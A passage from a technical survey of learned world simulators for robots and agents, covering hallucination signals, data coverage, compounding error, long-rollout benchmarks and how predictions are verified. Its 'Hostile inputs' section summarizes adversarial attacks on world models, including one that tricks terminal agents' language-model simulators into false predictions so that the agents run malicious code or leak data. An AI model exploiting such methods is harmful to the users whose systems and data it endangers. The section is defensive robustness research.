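Inter-seed variance repeats the prediction N times from different noise and measures how far the results ẑ₁, …, ẑ_N spread around their mean z̄:

u_s = average of ‖ẑᵢ − z̄‖² over the N runs

All three rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

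They compared the adjusted signals with real error on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. For each rollout, they measured the gain over a video that repeats the last frame, meaning how much closer the rollout came to the true video, pixel by pixel. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this gain, so higher warnings went with worse rollouts. They also tested how well each signal detects two kinds of failure. A model counts as ignoring actions if shuffling them raises its error by less than 10%, and a rollout counts as divergent if it is no better than the repeated frame. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

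| Predictor | Actions ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual, adjusted for motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, adjusted for motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, adjusted for motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, unadjusted | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames recorded for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

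These scores are good, but the amount of motion detects divergence nearly as well without using the model's predictions. This is probably because of how divergence is defined. When little moves, repeating a frame is almost perfectly accurate and hard to beat, so a rollout can count as divergent without containing anything absurd. Dividing the signals by m raises them in those same scenes, which may explain part of their success and part of the −0.80. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, where the best one scores 0.887 and motion scores 0.803.

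A low warning signal is also weaker evidence than a high one, because all three signals measure only whether the model's outputs agree with one another. A model that had learned to show a lifted fruit after every grasp, even a failed one, could produce the same clean lift from every seed, decode it without trouble and converge on it early. Inter-seed variance can also be high when the model is right, since a rolled die should give different results from different seeds.

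### Whether thin coverage causes hallucination

Hansen and Wang plot where the agent or a key object spent its time in four tasks and where the tokenizer residual was high. High residuals cluster at the edges of the visited region. This is only a correlation, and states at the edge may be difficult for other reasons, such as a maze having its corners there. The most direct measures of coverage in their comparison are the weakest predictors. The number of frames recorded for a task predicts barely better than guessing, and distance to the nearest neighbours does worse than all three signals. That could mean that coverage matters less than they claim, or that neither number measures it well.

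Hansen and Wang's stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. The 20 largest tasks contain 26% of the frames, and the 20 smallest contain 0.7%. They trained the model further while sampling each task equally often instead of each frame. Doing this for both the tokenizer and the dynamics model improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels over the base model and lowered all three warnings. Rebalancing only the dynamics model's data raised the ratio that measures sensitivity to actions by 0.27, whereas rebalancing only the tokenizer's data raised it by 0.02. Both versions had the same amount of extra training, so the choice of data must have caused most of that difference.

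As a harder test, they fine-tuned the model on 50 trajectories from each of the ten held-out tasks, varying only who or what chose the actions. In the curiosity condition, a planner searched for trajectories with a high tokenizer residual and ran them in the environment to gather data where the model was likely to be wrong. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and a random policy gets 0.118.

| Source of the 50 trajectories per task | Rollout gain over repeated frame | Planning score |
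|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | −12.52 dB | 0.276 |
| No action at all | +0.66 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.02 dB | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data collection led to higher scores than random actions with the same number of trajectories, and it reached about 90% of the score from expert or human data without needing an expert. This supports the claim that filling gaps prevents errors. But fine-tuning on data from random actions or no action made the predicted video far more accurate and made planning worse than no fine-tuning. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning needs accuracy mainly in the narrow region where a competent agent goes. The planner also begins its search from a policy that copies recorded actions, so recordings of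 an agent doing nothing may have given the search a worse starting point. The scores rest on only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

The results also depend on the test set. When Hansen and Wang tested only on expert trajectories, expert data gave better rollouts than human play, and when they tested only on human play, the order reversed. This illustrates the coverage gap, since how well a dataset covers what the simulator will face depends on the policy being run.

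Experiments on backgrounds suggest that coverage is one cause among several. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) tested DINO-WM in a maze, where five changes to the background cut its success rate by 21.5% on average and by 40% in the worst case. Altering the backgrounds in 40% of the training data reduced the average drop to 7.8%, as the coverage account predicts. But the paper's own model, which has a different encoder, showed no average drop, so missing data does not fully explain the errors. Its encoder adds a stage based on bisimulation, the idea that two observations should get the same code if the same things follow from them. Evidence from policies is also mixed. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports that policies which learn to predict video as well as actions do better than others on familiar tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones, and that large and varied training data can make up for either weakness.

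A cleaner test of cause is to remove only one kind of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on all the records from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same records without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms properly. The missing data therefore caused the failure, which was not visible in the average score. Versions trained without the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because the network applied what it had learned from storms elsewhere. Coverage therefore depends on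 more than whether the training data includes the same event in the same place, though learning from weaker storms was not enough.

Weather models take no actions, but an older experiment found a similar effect in networks that choose taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on turn-by-turn directions through New York. The networks almost always produced valid routes, but many more routes failed when the researchers forced detours. A street map reconstructed from the networks' output also contained streets that do not exist. Networks trained on random walks through the city handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because random walks include more wrong turns. The parallel is loose because these networks chose routes and did not simulate an environment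 for someone else's policy.

The evidence shows that thin coverage in the training data causes hallucination and that better-chosen data can reduce it. It does not show that hallucination is "inherently" a coverage problem. Hansen and Wang trained one architecture at one size, entirely on simulated tasks, so they could not compare the effect of the data with the effect of the design. Some errors, such as misjudging the weight of an untouched melon, also occur because the input lacks the necessary information.

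### Hostile inputs

Changes in lighting happen by accident, but an attacker can search for the worst possible change. Researchers usually study this by letting the attacker shift every pixel by a small, bounded amount and giving them full access to the model's weights. Most real attackers would have less access, so the results show the worst case, not how often it would happen.

Rathbun and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind on models that predict vectors. In a state hallucination attack, the model encodes the altered image almost as it would an image of a different scene, so every rollout starts from the wrong state. A dynamic shift attack keeps the scene recognizable but changes the predicted effects of actions, so a command to stop might produce the prediction for speeding up. This can corrupt planning, testing and training, and a policy trained on such rollouts would learn to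 give the wrong command.

Rathbun and colleagues' main theoretical result is that the encoder has to be robust before the dynamics model can be. If the encoder gives the same code to an altered image of one scene and an image of another, the dynamics model receives identical input and has to make the same prediction for both. When the two scenes require different predictions, that prediction must be wrong for at least one of them, and further training of the dynamics model can't change that. The researchers trained encoders on altered images and report significant improvements in robustness on four families of models, including DINO-WM and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3.

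Simpler defences have done less well. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn their policies inside a latent-dynamics model, on 20 simulated control tasks. Attacks on the agent's value estimates or internal dynamics could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at its choice of action. Attacks did the most harm when they came early in an episode or altered many of its frames. Defences that cleaned up the image, such as compression, smoothing and added noise, gave only limited recovery once the attacker took them into account. A defence that stops a fixed attack may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

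Memory can prolong the effect of a single altered frame, depending on the model's design. In a small experiment, Parmar measured the error caused by an altered frame, comparing models that carry their state forward with ones that encode each frame afresh. One step later, carrying state forward made the error 2.26 times as large in a recurrent model but only 0.65 times as large in a simplified stochastic one. Training on attacked inputs reduced the effect by 59.5%. Parmar also probed a released DreamerV3 model, a widely used agent of the same family, but found only that its actions shifted, so the 2.26-fold increase may not apply to full-scale systems.

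Simulators of text environments have the same weakness. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a computer terminal and use a language model to predict what a command will do before they run it. Attackers could induce false predictions in up to 95% of cases, which could lead an agent to run malicious code or leak private data. A false prediction is dangerous here even if the agent's policy is sound, because the agent relies on the simulator to judge whether a command is safe.

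## Reliability over long rollouts

A simulator's input can become corrupted even without an attacker, because a rollout feeds the simulator's own errors back into it. How long a rollout stays within tolerance depends on how much error each step adds and how much earlier errors grow or shrink.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulator tracks the position of a fruit on a table. Let dₙ be the distance between the predicted position and the true one after n steps. At the next step the simulator adds a new error of at most e, and the environment multiplies the old error by at most L:

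dₙ₊₁ ≤ L·dₙ + e

The rollout starts from a real observation, so d₀ = 0. Then d₁ is at most e, d₂ is at most e + Le, and so on. After H steps the terms form a geometric series:

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is eH. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits a result of this kind to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues.

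L depends on the situation. Two fruits released at slightly different points in a bowl end up close together, so L is below 1. If a gripper pushes a fruit across a flat table, a millimetre of error stays about a millimetre, so L is close to 1. On a ridge, where a small difference decides which way the fruit rolls, L is above 1. With e = 1 mm, the bound gives these limits:

| L | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 60 steps |
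|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.6 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 30 mm | 60 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 165 mm | 3 m |

L also determines how much a more accurate simulator helps. With a tolerance of 20 mm, halving e doubles the guaranteed horizon from 20 steps to 40 when L = 1, but extends it only from 11 steps to 16 when L = 1.1.

The usual one-step test gives the simulator a real history and measures the error in its next prediction. In a rollout, part of the history is generated. The bound still holds if e is the error on real histories, but L must then be the factor by which the simulator itself amplifies differences in its input, which the one-step test does not measure. A network that amplifies small flaws in a generated frame can therefore have an excellent one-step score but a short horizon.

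The bound is least useful at contact. If the fingers close one millimetre too far to the side, the fruit may stay on the table instead of rising 30 centimetres, which makes L about 300 for that step. Errors in manipulation can therefore stay small for many steps and then jump.

### From wrong states to wrong scores

Someone who tests a policy usually wants to know its total reward, not the exact position of every object. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds a simulator's error in that total. It assumes that each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. This discounted total is the policy's return, which can't exceed R/(1 − γ).

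Let ε now stand for the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one. If the simulator has the right rewards, then for any policy:

|simulated return − real return| ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the largest possible return, and the other from the number of steps over which errors can build up. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter and the largest return is 100R. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma's bound on the error is 99R, which is so close to the largest return that it rules out very little.

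Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the danger. The usual proof adds a further 1% error at every step, even for rollouts that have already left the true path, but a rollout can leave it for the first time only once. Counting only first departures guarantees that the simulated and real distributions overlap by at least (1 − ε)^H after H steps, which is 37% after 100 steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler sum that bounds the difference by min(Hε, 1), which does not guarantee any overlap after 100 steps. In the example above, Lobel and Parr's bound on the return is about 50R instead of 99R.

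They show that their bound can't be improved without further assumptions by constructing an environment that reaches it. The environment has two states, one that gives the full reward forever and one that gives none. The agent stays in the first state in reality, but in the simulator it moves to the second with probability ε at each step and never returns. Every error removes all future reward, and no later error cancels it. Most errors in a robot video are milder, since a misdrawn shadow doesn't affect the reward and a robot can often try again after a missed grasp.

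The lemma is also pessimistic because ε is the largest error over all states and actions, including ones the policy never reaches. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the real environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one that adds a term for how much the tested policy differs from the one that collected the data.

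None of these versions is very informative about a simulator that predicts a single image for each step. The total variation distance between two distributions that never overlap is 1, even if the images they produce are nearly identical. If the environment is also deterministic, a prediction that is wrong by one shade of grey in one pixel has ε = 1, the same as a picture of a different room. Developers often train simulators to reduce pixel error, which does not make ε small, and the models can then produce images of situations that could never occur. Jiang thinks this mismatch explains why learned simulators have a worse reputation for compounding errors than the theory suggests.

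### When only the statistics can match

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences between two runs grow until the runs share only their general character. Learned weather models work by rollout, typically predicting the atmosphere a few hours ahead and feeding the result back in. If small temperature errors double every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 6.4 degrees after 12 days. Measuring today's temperature twice as accurately would delay that by only two days.

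No measurement of the atmosphere is exact, so even a model with perfect physics would eventually mispredict individual storms. A three-day forecast can reasonably be expected to match the actual weather, which is trajectory agreement. A climate simulation that runs for decades can be expected to show only statistical agreement, such as the right average rainfall or number of heatwaves per decade, so putting a storm on the wrong day in its thirtieth year is not a fault.

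Statistical agreement is easier to achieve for the wrong reasons. For example, the simulator that matched the recordings' success rate did so while ignoring its commands. Climate models have a similar problem, because matching the last century's weather does not show that a model will respond correctly to carbon dioxide levels outside the record.

Robot manipulation falls between these cases. The arm's path is predictable, but whether a grasp at the edge of the fingers succeeds may depend on differences too small for any camera to detect. Suppose such a grasp succeeds 60% of the time. A perfect simulator would also show success in 60% of its runs, but a run would match the outcome of a single real recording only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A simulator that always showed success would match 60% of the time and so score higher.

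Jiang proves that unlimited data does not solve this problem. In his example, the environment moves at random to one of two states. Choosing left earns one point in the first state and nothing in the second, and choosing right does the opposite. A wrong model always predicts a third state in which either choice earns half a point. When an evaluator replays recorded random choices through both models, the mean squared error in reward is 0.5 for the true model and 0.25 for the wrong one. But a policy that looks at the state before choosing earns one point every time, while the wrong model predicts half a point.

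Training a weather model only to minimize squared error favours smooth forecasts at long range, because an average of the possible storms has a lower error than any one sharp storm. These forecasts contain too few extreme winds.

Comparing a simulator's statistics with reality requires repeated runs of both. Most video simulators start each prediction from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. Results should vary across seeds as much as they do across repeated real runs. If a grasp always works in reality, any seed that produces a miss is an error, but if it works 60% of the time, a simulator that produces the same result for every seed is also wrong.

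A single good rollout is weak evidence of reliability. If 5% of a simulator's rollouts go badly wrong, one rollout will look fine 95% of the time. It takes 59 rollouts without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Real runs are harder to repeat than simulated ones, because objects such as fruit can't be put back in exactly the same place.

### Two-minute rollouts against real recordings

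The most direct evidence on long robot rollouts comes from a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, which is also the source of the phantom grasp. It contains 335 real episodes, totaling 9.7 hours, of picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People operated an AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a YAM robot in 75, a policy controlled the AgiBot G2 in 60, and the remaining 100 show a human hand.

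The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, of which about 40% fail. A simulator receives the first image and the recorded commands, and generates the whole episode. Duan and colleagues score the result from 0 to 100 on four metrics:

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Physical state correctness | GPT-5.5 writes short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as which fruit is in the basket, and checks them against the generated image |
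| Interaction spatial alignment | A vision network finds the arm and objects in the generated image and measures how far they are from their real positions |
| Key interaction area fidelity | Three measures of visual similarity compare the real and generated images, only where the arm and objects should be |
| Multi-view action coherence | The alignment measure is applied to the arm in three camera views |

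The overall single-view score averages the first three metrics. The fourth applies only to simulators that generate several views.

To validate the metrics, Duan and colleagues asked 119 people to compare 128 pairs of generated videos with the real recordings. Depending on the metric, the scores agreed with 88.1% to 93.2% of the participants' choices. GPT-5.5 also accepted all its statements when given the real images, but it had written the statements from those same images. A judge that accepted everything would also have passed this check. Human annotators separately checked that the statements were correct.

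In another test of the judge, GPT-5.5, the researchers took 40 cases and replaced an attempt's final image with the one from the previous attempt, then scored only the statements that had changed. Physical state correctness fell by 67.9% on average. If every changed statement was false of the older image, a perfect judge would have given a score of zero, so GPT-5.5 may have accepted about a third of the false statements.

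A physical score of 60 also does not mean that 60% of attempts had the right outcome. In the fruit task, GPT-5.5 writes a statement about every fruit whose position is clear, including fruits that nobody touched, so a video in which nothing moved would still earn points.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the robots and three on human hands, with Cosmos 3 in both groups. Before the AgiBot G2 test, they trained each robot model further on 1,779 one-minute episodes from the same robot, in which about 20% of attempts failed. These are the overall scores for the human-operated AgiBot G2 episodes:

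| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 |

Ranking the models after half a minute would have given the wrong order for long rollouts. Cosmos 3 falls from second place to nearly tied for last, while IRASim rises from near the bottom to second, overtaking Cosmos 3 at 70 seconds. Larger size did not mean less drift here, since IRASim has 0.7 billion parameters and Cosmos 3 has 16 billion.

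The whole-episode scores also understate the decline, because they include the first 30 seconds. Cosmos 3's alignment score is 67.41 over the first 30 seconds and 25.26 over the whole episode. If the scored frames are spread evenly over the episode, its average after the first 30 seconds is about 11. The same calculation gives about 6 for DreamDojo and 71 for GE-Sim 2.0.

GE-Sim 2.0's lead calls for some caution. The benchmark shares authors with both GE-Sim 2.0 and DreamDojo. GE-Sim 2.0 had also trained on the AgiBot G1, which is closely related to the test robot. On the YAM robot, its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds shrinks from 19.9 points to 6.6, and its whole-episode score is 51.19. It also uses four earlier frames for each prediction, while Cosmos 3, DreamDojo and IRASim use one. Duan and colleagues do not claim to know which of these differences matters.

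The margins of error come from resampling the episodes, so they show how much a score depends on the choice of episodes, but not how much it would change with a different seed. The score is also based on only one real run per episode, so it cannot separate a wrong prediction from a different but equally likely outcome. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing tasks with clear outcomes, but a borderline grasp can still succeed in one run and fail in another.

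### When the arm is right and the outcome is wrong

Over whole episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 96.96 for the arm's alignment across camera views but only 60.26 for physical correctness. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the generated arm stayed close to the real one and scored 80.8 for alignment, but the video showed a drawer still open that the real robot had closed, so it scored zero for physical correctness.

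All seven models placed the arm or hand more accurately than the objects. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated AgiBot episodes, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1.

The likely reason is that the commands keep supplying information about the arm. If each command gives the gripper's absolute position, the simulator can put the arm in the right place even if the previous frame was wrong. The commands don't include the fruit's position, so after the simulator mistakenly shows a fruit in the gripper, it has only its own images to correct the mistake. Absolute commands don't guarantee accuracy, though. GE-Sim 2.0 and Ctrl-World both receive them, and Ctrl-World's alignment score still fell by about half over whole episodes.

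A generated video can also show the right outcome but the wrong motion. In a towel-hanging episode, the video correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel, so its physical score was 100, but the arm and towel were so far from their real paths that its alignment score was only 9.7. This error might not matter for counting successes, but an engineer checking whether the arm would hit the drying rack would get the wrong answer.

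The physical score alone is not enough to judge a long rollout, as results on human-hand videos show. JointControlVideo's physical correctness was nearly the same over the first 30 seconds (55.47) as over the whole episode (56.33), but its alignment fell from 57.24 to 23.79 and its visual fidelity from 20.50 to 8.10. The physical score may have stayed steady partly because of statements about untouched objects.

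### What open-loop replay leaves untested

All these rollouts run in open loop, including the 60 that use commands a policy chose from observations of the real scene. Running in open loop makes the comparison fair, because both runs contain the same actions, but it removes the feedback between policy and simulator.

Suppose the real robot misses the fruit, goes back and tries again. If the simulator wrongly shows a successful first grasp, the replayed commands still send the gripper back to the table, now with a fruit in it. In closed loop, the policy would see the fruit in the gripper and carry it to the basket. The replay therefore doesn't reveal the false success that would occur in a closed-loop test. The simulated second attempt also starts from a different state than the real second attempt, so its score partly reflects the simulator's error on the first.

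Closed-loop feedback can also reduce errors. A policy that sees the gripper drifting to the left may steer it back, both in the simulator and in reality. Replay cannot show whether this happens, or whether the generated images are clear enough for the policy to react normally. A simulator may therefore do better or worse with a policy in control than it does in replay.

The policy episodes test unfamiliar commands, including hesitations and corrections. They last 23 seconds on average, so the closest comparison is the first 30 seconds of the human-operated episodes. Between those and the policy episodes, physical correctness fell from 72.54 to 57.03 for GE-Sim 2.0 and from 51.15 to 27.22 for Ctrl-World, but rose from 55.64 to 62.18 for IRASim. The two declines may have occurred because the training data contained few such commands. The comparison is rough, though, because the policy episodes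 include no drawer task and the margins of error are about seven points.

### Simulators made of text

Text environments make a closed-loop test much easier, because a researcher can reset them exactly and run them thousands of times. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate four of them over many turns: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a mock online shop). The training data came from runs with GPT-4o as the agent, 40,000 in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop.

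In the long-rollout test, an agent acts inside the simulator, and its recorded actions are then replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the agent's success rate in this replay divided by its success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table shows averages over seven agents for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Environment | Correct next replies | Success in reality | Success in simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
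|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 61.51% | 58.16% | 59.19% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 45.43% | 42.10% | 41.13% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 99.47% | 99.92% | 91.58% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 30.17% | 21.79% | 20.13% | 0.67 |

Text has an advantage over video because it describes the world in discrete facts. A drawer is open or closed, and a network that is slightly less confident than it should be still writes the right word, so the small error doesn't carry into the next step. ALFWorld and SciWorld also have fixed rules, and the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see.

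WebShop is harder because the simulator has to invent search results without access to the shop's catalogue. If every wrong reply ruined the run, an accuracy of 79.05% would leave only about 10% of ten-step runs intact. The actual ratio was 0.67, which implies that many wrong replies were harmless, presumably because an incorrect description of one product matters little if the agent buys another.

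Some individual cases have large errors that do not show in the averages. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the simulator, but the same actions completed only 69% of them in the real game. When it acted in the real game from the start, it completed 97%. The simulator had therefore accepted actions that did not work. Learned simulators can also underestimate success, as the WebShop simulator did on average.

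The consistency ratio also compares only totals, so an agent could fail at tasks it normally completes, complete as many others by luck, and still have a ratio of 1. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld with a second simulator based on Llama 3.1 (1.27).

A simulator that drifts over a whole shopping trip can still be useful for predicting a single step. An agent in WebShop cannot undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the other six agents gained between one and six percentage points. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was only 25.6%. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the context in which the agent acts, making the simulator's predictions less accurate.

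### Returning to real observations

One way to stop errors from growing is re-anchoring, which means replacing a generated observation with a real one from time to time. In the earlier example with e = 1 mm and L = 1.1, the error could reach 165 mm after 30 steps. Re-anchoring every ten steps resets the error to zero each time, so it never exceeds 16 mm.

Li and colleagues tried this in WebShop by starting rollouts with real search results. The GPT-4o agent's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The effect is large, but it comes from one agent in one environment, and the real results removed the part of the task the simulator was worst at.

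The search results were easy to obtain because they do not depend on what the agent does afterwards. But a real image of a robot's table after ten commands exists only if someone has carried out those commands. A planner can execute the first move of its plan, take a real picture and plan again, so it needs accurate predictions only over the length of each plan.

Re-anchoring helps less with training or testing a policy, where the simulator is used to avoid running the robot. An engineer can start many short rollouts from different points in existing recordings. Each is more accurate than a long rollout, but even together they do not show whether the policy can finish the whole task, and they start only from situations already recorded.

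### Training on the simulator's own rollouts

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the simulation lemma that improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator, since better mathematics cannot shrink the worst-case gap.

Ordinary training gives the simulator a real history at every step, so it does not learn to continue from the flawed images it will receive in a rollout. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by further training Ctrl-World, one of the models whose scores fell sharply in the two-minute test.

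At each training step, the model first generates zero to nine short clips in a row, each based on the ones before. It then generates 16 alternative continuations, each with different noise. The researchers compare each continuation with the real recording, using three measures of visual similarity, and adjust the model towards the better ones and away from the worse ones. Varying the number of initial clips trains the model on both slightly and badly damaged histories.

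They tested the result on rollouts of about 11 seconds from DROID, a large public dataset of robot recordings. On the external cameras, LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, fell by 14%, from 0.081 to 0.070, and by 16.3% when they counted only pixels showing objects. On the wrist camera, SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, rose by 9.1%. People who saw the new and old versions beside the real recording preferred the new one in 174 of 217 comparisons (80%).

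Much of this gain may come from training on generated histories. In a simpler version, Bardhan and colleagues trained the model to predict the real next frames from its own flawed history, without ranking alternatives. On ten-clip rollouts, the two versions differed by only 0.17 decibels on the external cameras and 0.23 on the wrist camera. The ranking method takes more compute because the model has to generate 16 continuations for each update.

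The improved simulator also produced better training data in a small experiment. Bardhan and colleagues trained a policy on 50 simulated rollouts of a block-picking task and tested it on a real robot, with five trials for each of four blocks. Average progress through the task was 35% for the original policy, 56% after training on Ctrl-World's rollouts and 67% after training on the improved simulator's.

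PAN, a model from the same team as *World Reasoning Arena*, also uses a form of training on its own output. Over nine rounds of instructions, its consistency score stayed nearly flat, while the score of another model, WAN 2.1, fell from about 90% to 30%. The team credits the training method but did not test PAN without it. The score measures whether the video keeps its content and style and does not compare it with a real recording, so a video in which a phantom grasp stayed in view for all nine rounds could score well.

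The same weakness affects Bardhan and colleagues' method, because its rewards measure visual similarity and do not enforce physical constraints. It can even reward an impossible event. If the generated history wrongly shows a fruit in the gripper when the gripper in the real recording is empty, the continuation most similar to the recording is one in which the fruit vanishes. The new model's images deteriorate more slowly than the old one's, but they still do so within 11 seconds, less than a tenth of the length of the two-minute episodes.

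## Verifiability: what a prediction can be checked against

To measure how far a rollout has drifted, we have to compare it with something independent of the simulator. Researchers use six such references. The table ranks them by how much we can learn from a passed check about what would really happen after a particular action.

| Yardstick | What it can refute | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
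| Paired real execution | Any visible departure from what happened | Actions nobody ran, and anything the sensors missed |
| Reference simulator | Any departure from the reference, including in contact forces | Errors in the reference itself |
| Known physical laws | Impossible events, such as a fruit rising untouched | Which of the possible events would occur |
| Executing the actions a video implies | A success that the motions in the video would not produce | Whether the video followed the commands it was given |
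| Human ratings | Events that look wrong to a person | False outcomes that look plausible |
| Model judge | Events that the judge recognizes as wrong | Plausible false outcomes, and the judge's own mistakes |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because a weaker standard sometimes covers cases that a stronger one can't. For example, a recording covers only the action it shows, while the law of gravity also applies to actions that no robot has ever carried out.

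### Real runs, reference simulators and physical laws

When a prediction is compared with a paired execution, such as a recording in WorldOracle, any difference larger than the normal variation between real runs is an error in the simulator. This is the only check that compares a prediction directly with reality, but a match can still hide an error. For example, the camera may show a fruit in the gripper without showing that it is about to slip.

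A reference simulator can repeat a run exactly and output contact forces that no camera records. Agreement with the simulator shows that a prediction is accurate only as far as the simulator itself matches reality, so developers have to compare it with real runs first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWM-Bench*, did this for simulated copies of real tabletop scenes. For each task, they replayed ten successful and ten failed runs of a real arm in the copy and report that the outcomes were consistent. Even if all 20 matched, the true rate of disagreement on a task could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

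A prediction can be checked against physical laws without a recording of the real outcome. If a generated fruit rises while nothing touches it, the video is wrong whatever the commands were. But physical laws usually allow more than one outcome. A gripper can lift the fruit or miss it without breaking Newton's laws, and a few millimetres may decide which happens. A phantom grasp therefore breaks a law if the fingers visibly close beside the fruit, but not if the simulator has also moved the fingers to the right place. Many laws also relate masses and forces, which a video doesn't show.

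### Carrying out the actions in the video

Jiang and colleagues' main experiment tests whether the motions in a generated video would achieve what the video shows. A video model receives a starting image and a written task, and generates a video of a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. For a robot arm, an inverse model estimates the joint commands from consecutive frames. For a hand, a tracker locates the thumb and fingers, and software converts their positions into gripper positions. A simulated arm then carries out the motions in a simulated copy of the scene, and automatic checks record whether it makes contact, lifts the object and finishes the task. No physical robot is used in this step, so the results also depend on the reference simulator.

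These are the success rates for an easy task and a longer one:

| Model | Hand, pick up object | Hand, put in drawer | Robot, pick up object | Robot, put in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 23% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 57% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 73% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Wan 2.6 | 83% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned on robot data | not tested | not tested | 50% | 20% |

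Jiang and colleagues suggest that hand videos do better because large video datasets contain far more people than robots. Fine-tuning Cosmos on 50 real recordings per task helped considerably, but with about ten runs per task, a single run can account for a ten-point difference.

Many of the hand videos fail at the moment of lifting. When the task was to put an object on a plate, the simulated arm following Cosmos's videos touched the object in 90% of runs but lifted it in only 20%. In one video from Wan 2.6, an object rises although the fingers only touch it. When the simulated arm made the same motion, the object stayed on the table. The hand videos had nearly perfect scores on PAI-Bench, which rates how plausible a video looks, and their scores barely differed between models.

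A replay can also fail because the software extracted the motions incorrectly. To check this, Jiang and colleagues ran the software on real videos of successful runs. The replay succeeded 97.1% of the time for hands and 95.7% for robots, so extraction errors are rare on real footage. They are probably more common on generated footage, where the robot arm is often distorted. Co and colleagues' finding that inverse models do much worse on unfamiliar motions also suggests this.

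RoboWM-Bench counts only completed tasks, so a video that correctly predicted a miss would score zero. It therefore measures whether a video would make a good demonstration, which matters for planning and generating training data, but not whether a simulator correctly predicts what a given policy will do. To measure that, an evaluator would have to start from the policy's commands and give credit whenever the video and the replay agree, including when both show a failure.

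### People and models as judges

People can rate any video without a robot or a reference simulator. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings for 14 video generators from 2024, using 350 prompts from seven domains, including robotics and driving. Sixty-five people cast 8,336 votes, answering eight questions for each, which gave about 67,000 labels. One question scores how fully the video carries out the instruction, from 0 to 3. Two cover visual quality, and the other five cover physics: whether objects stay still unless pushed, solids keep their shape, liquids flow naturally, objects don't pass through each other and nothing floats. The highest possible total is 10.

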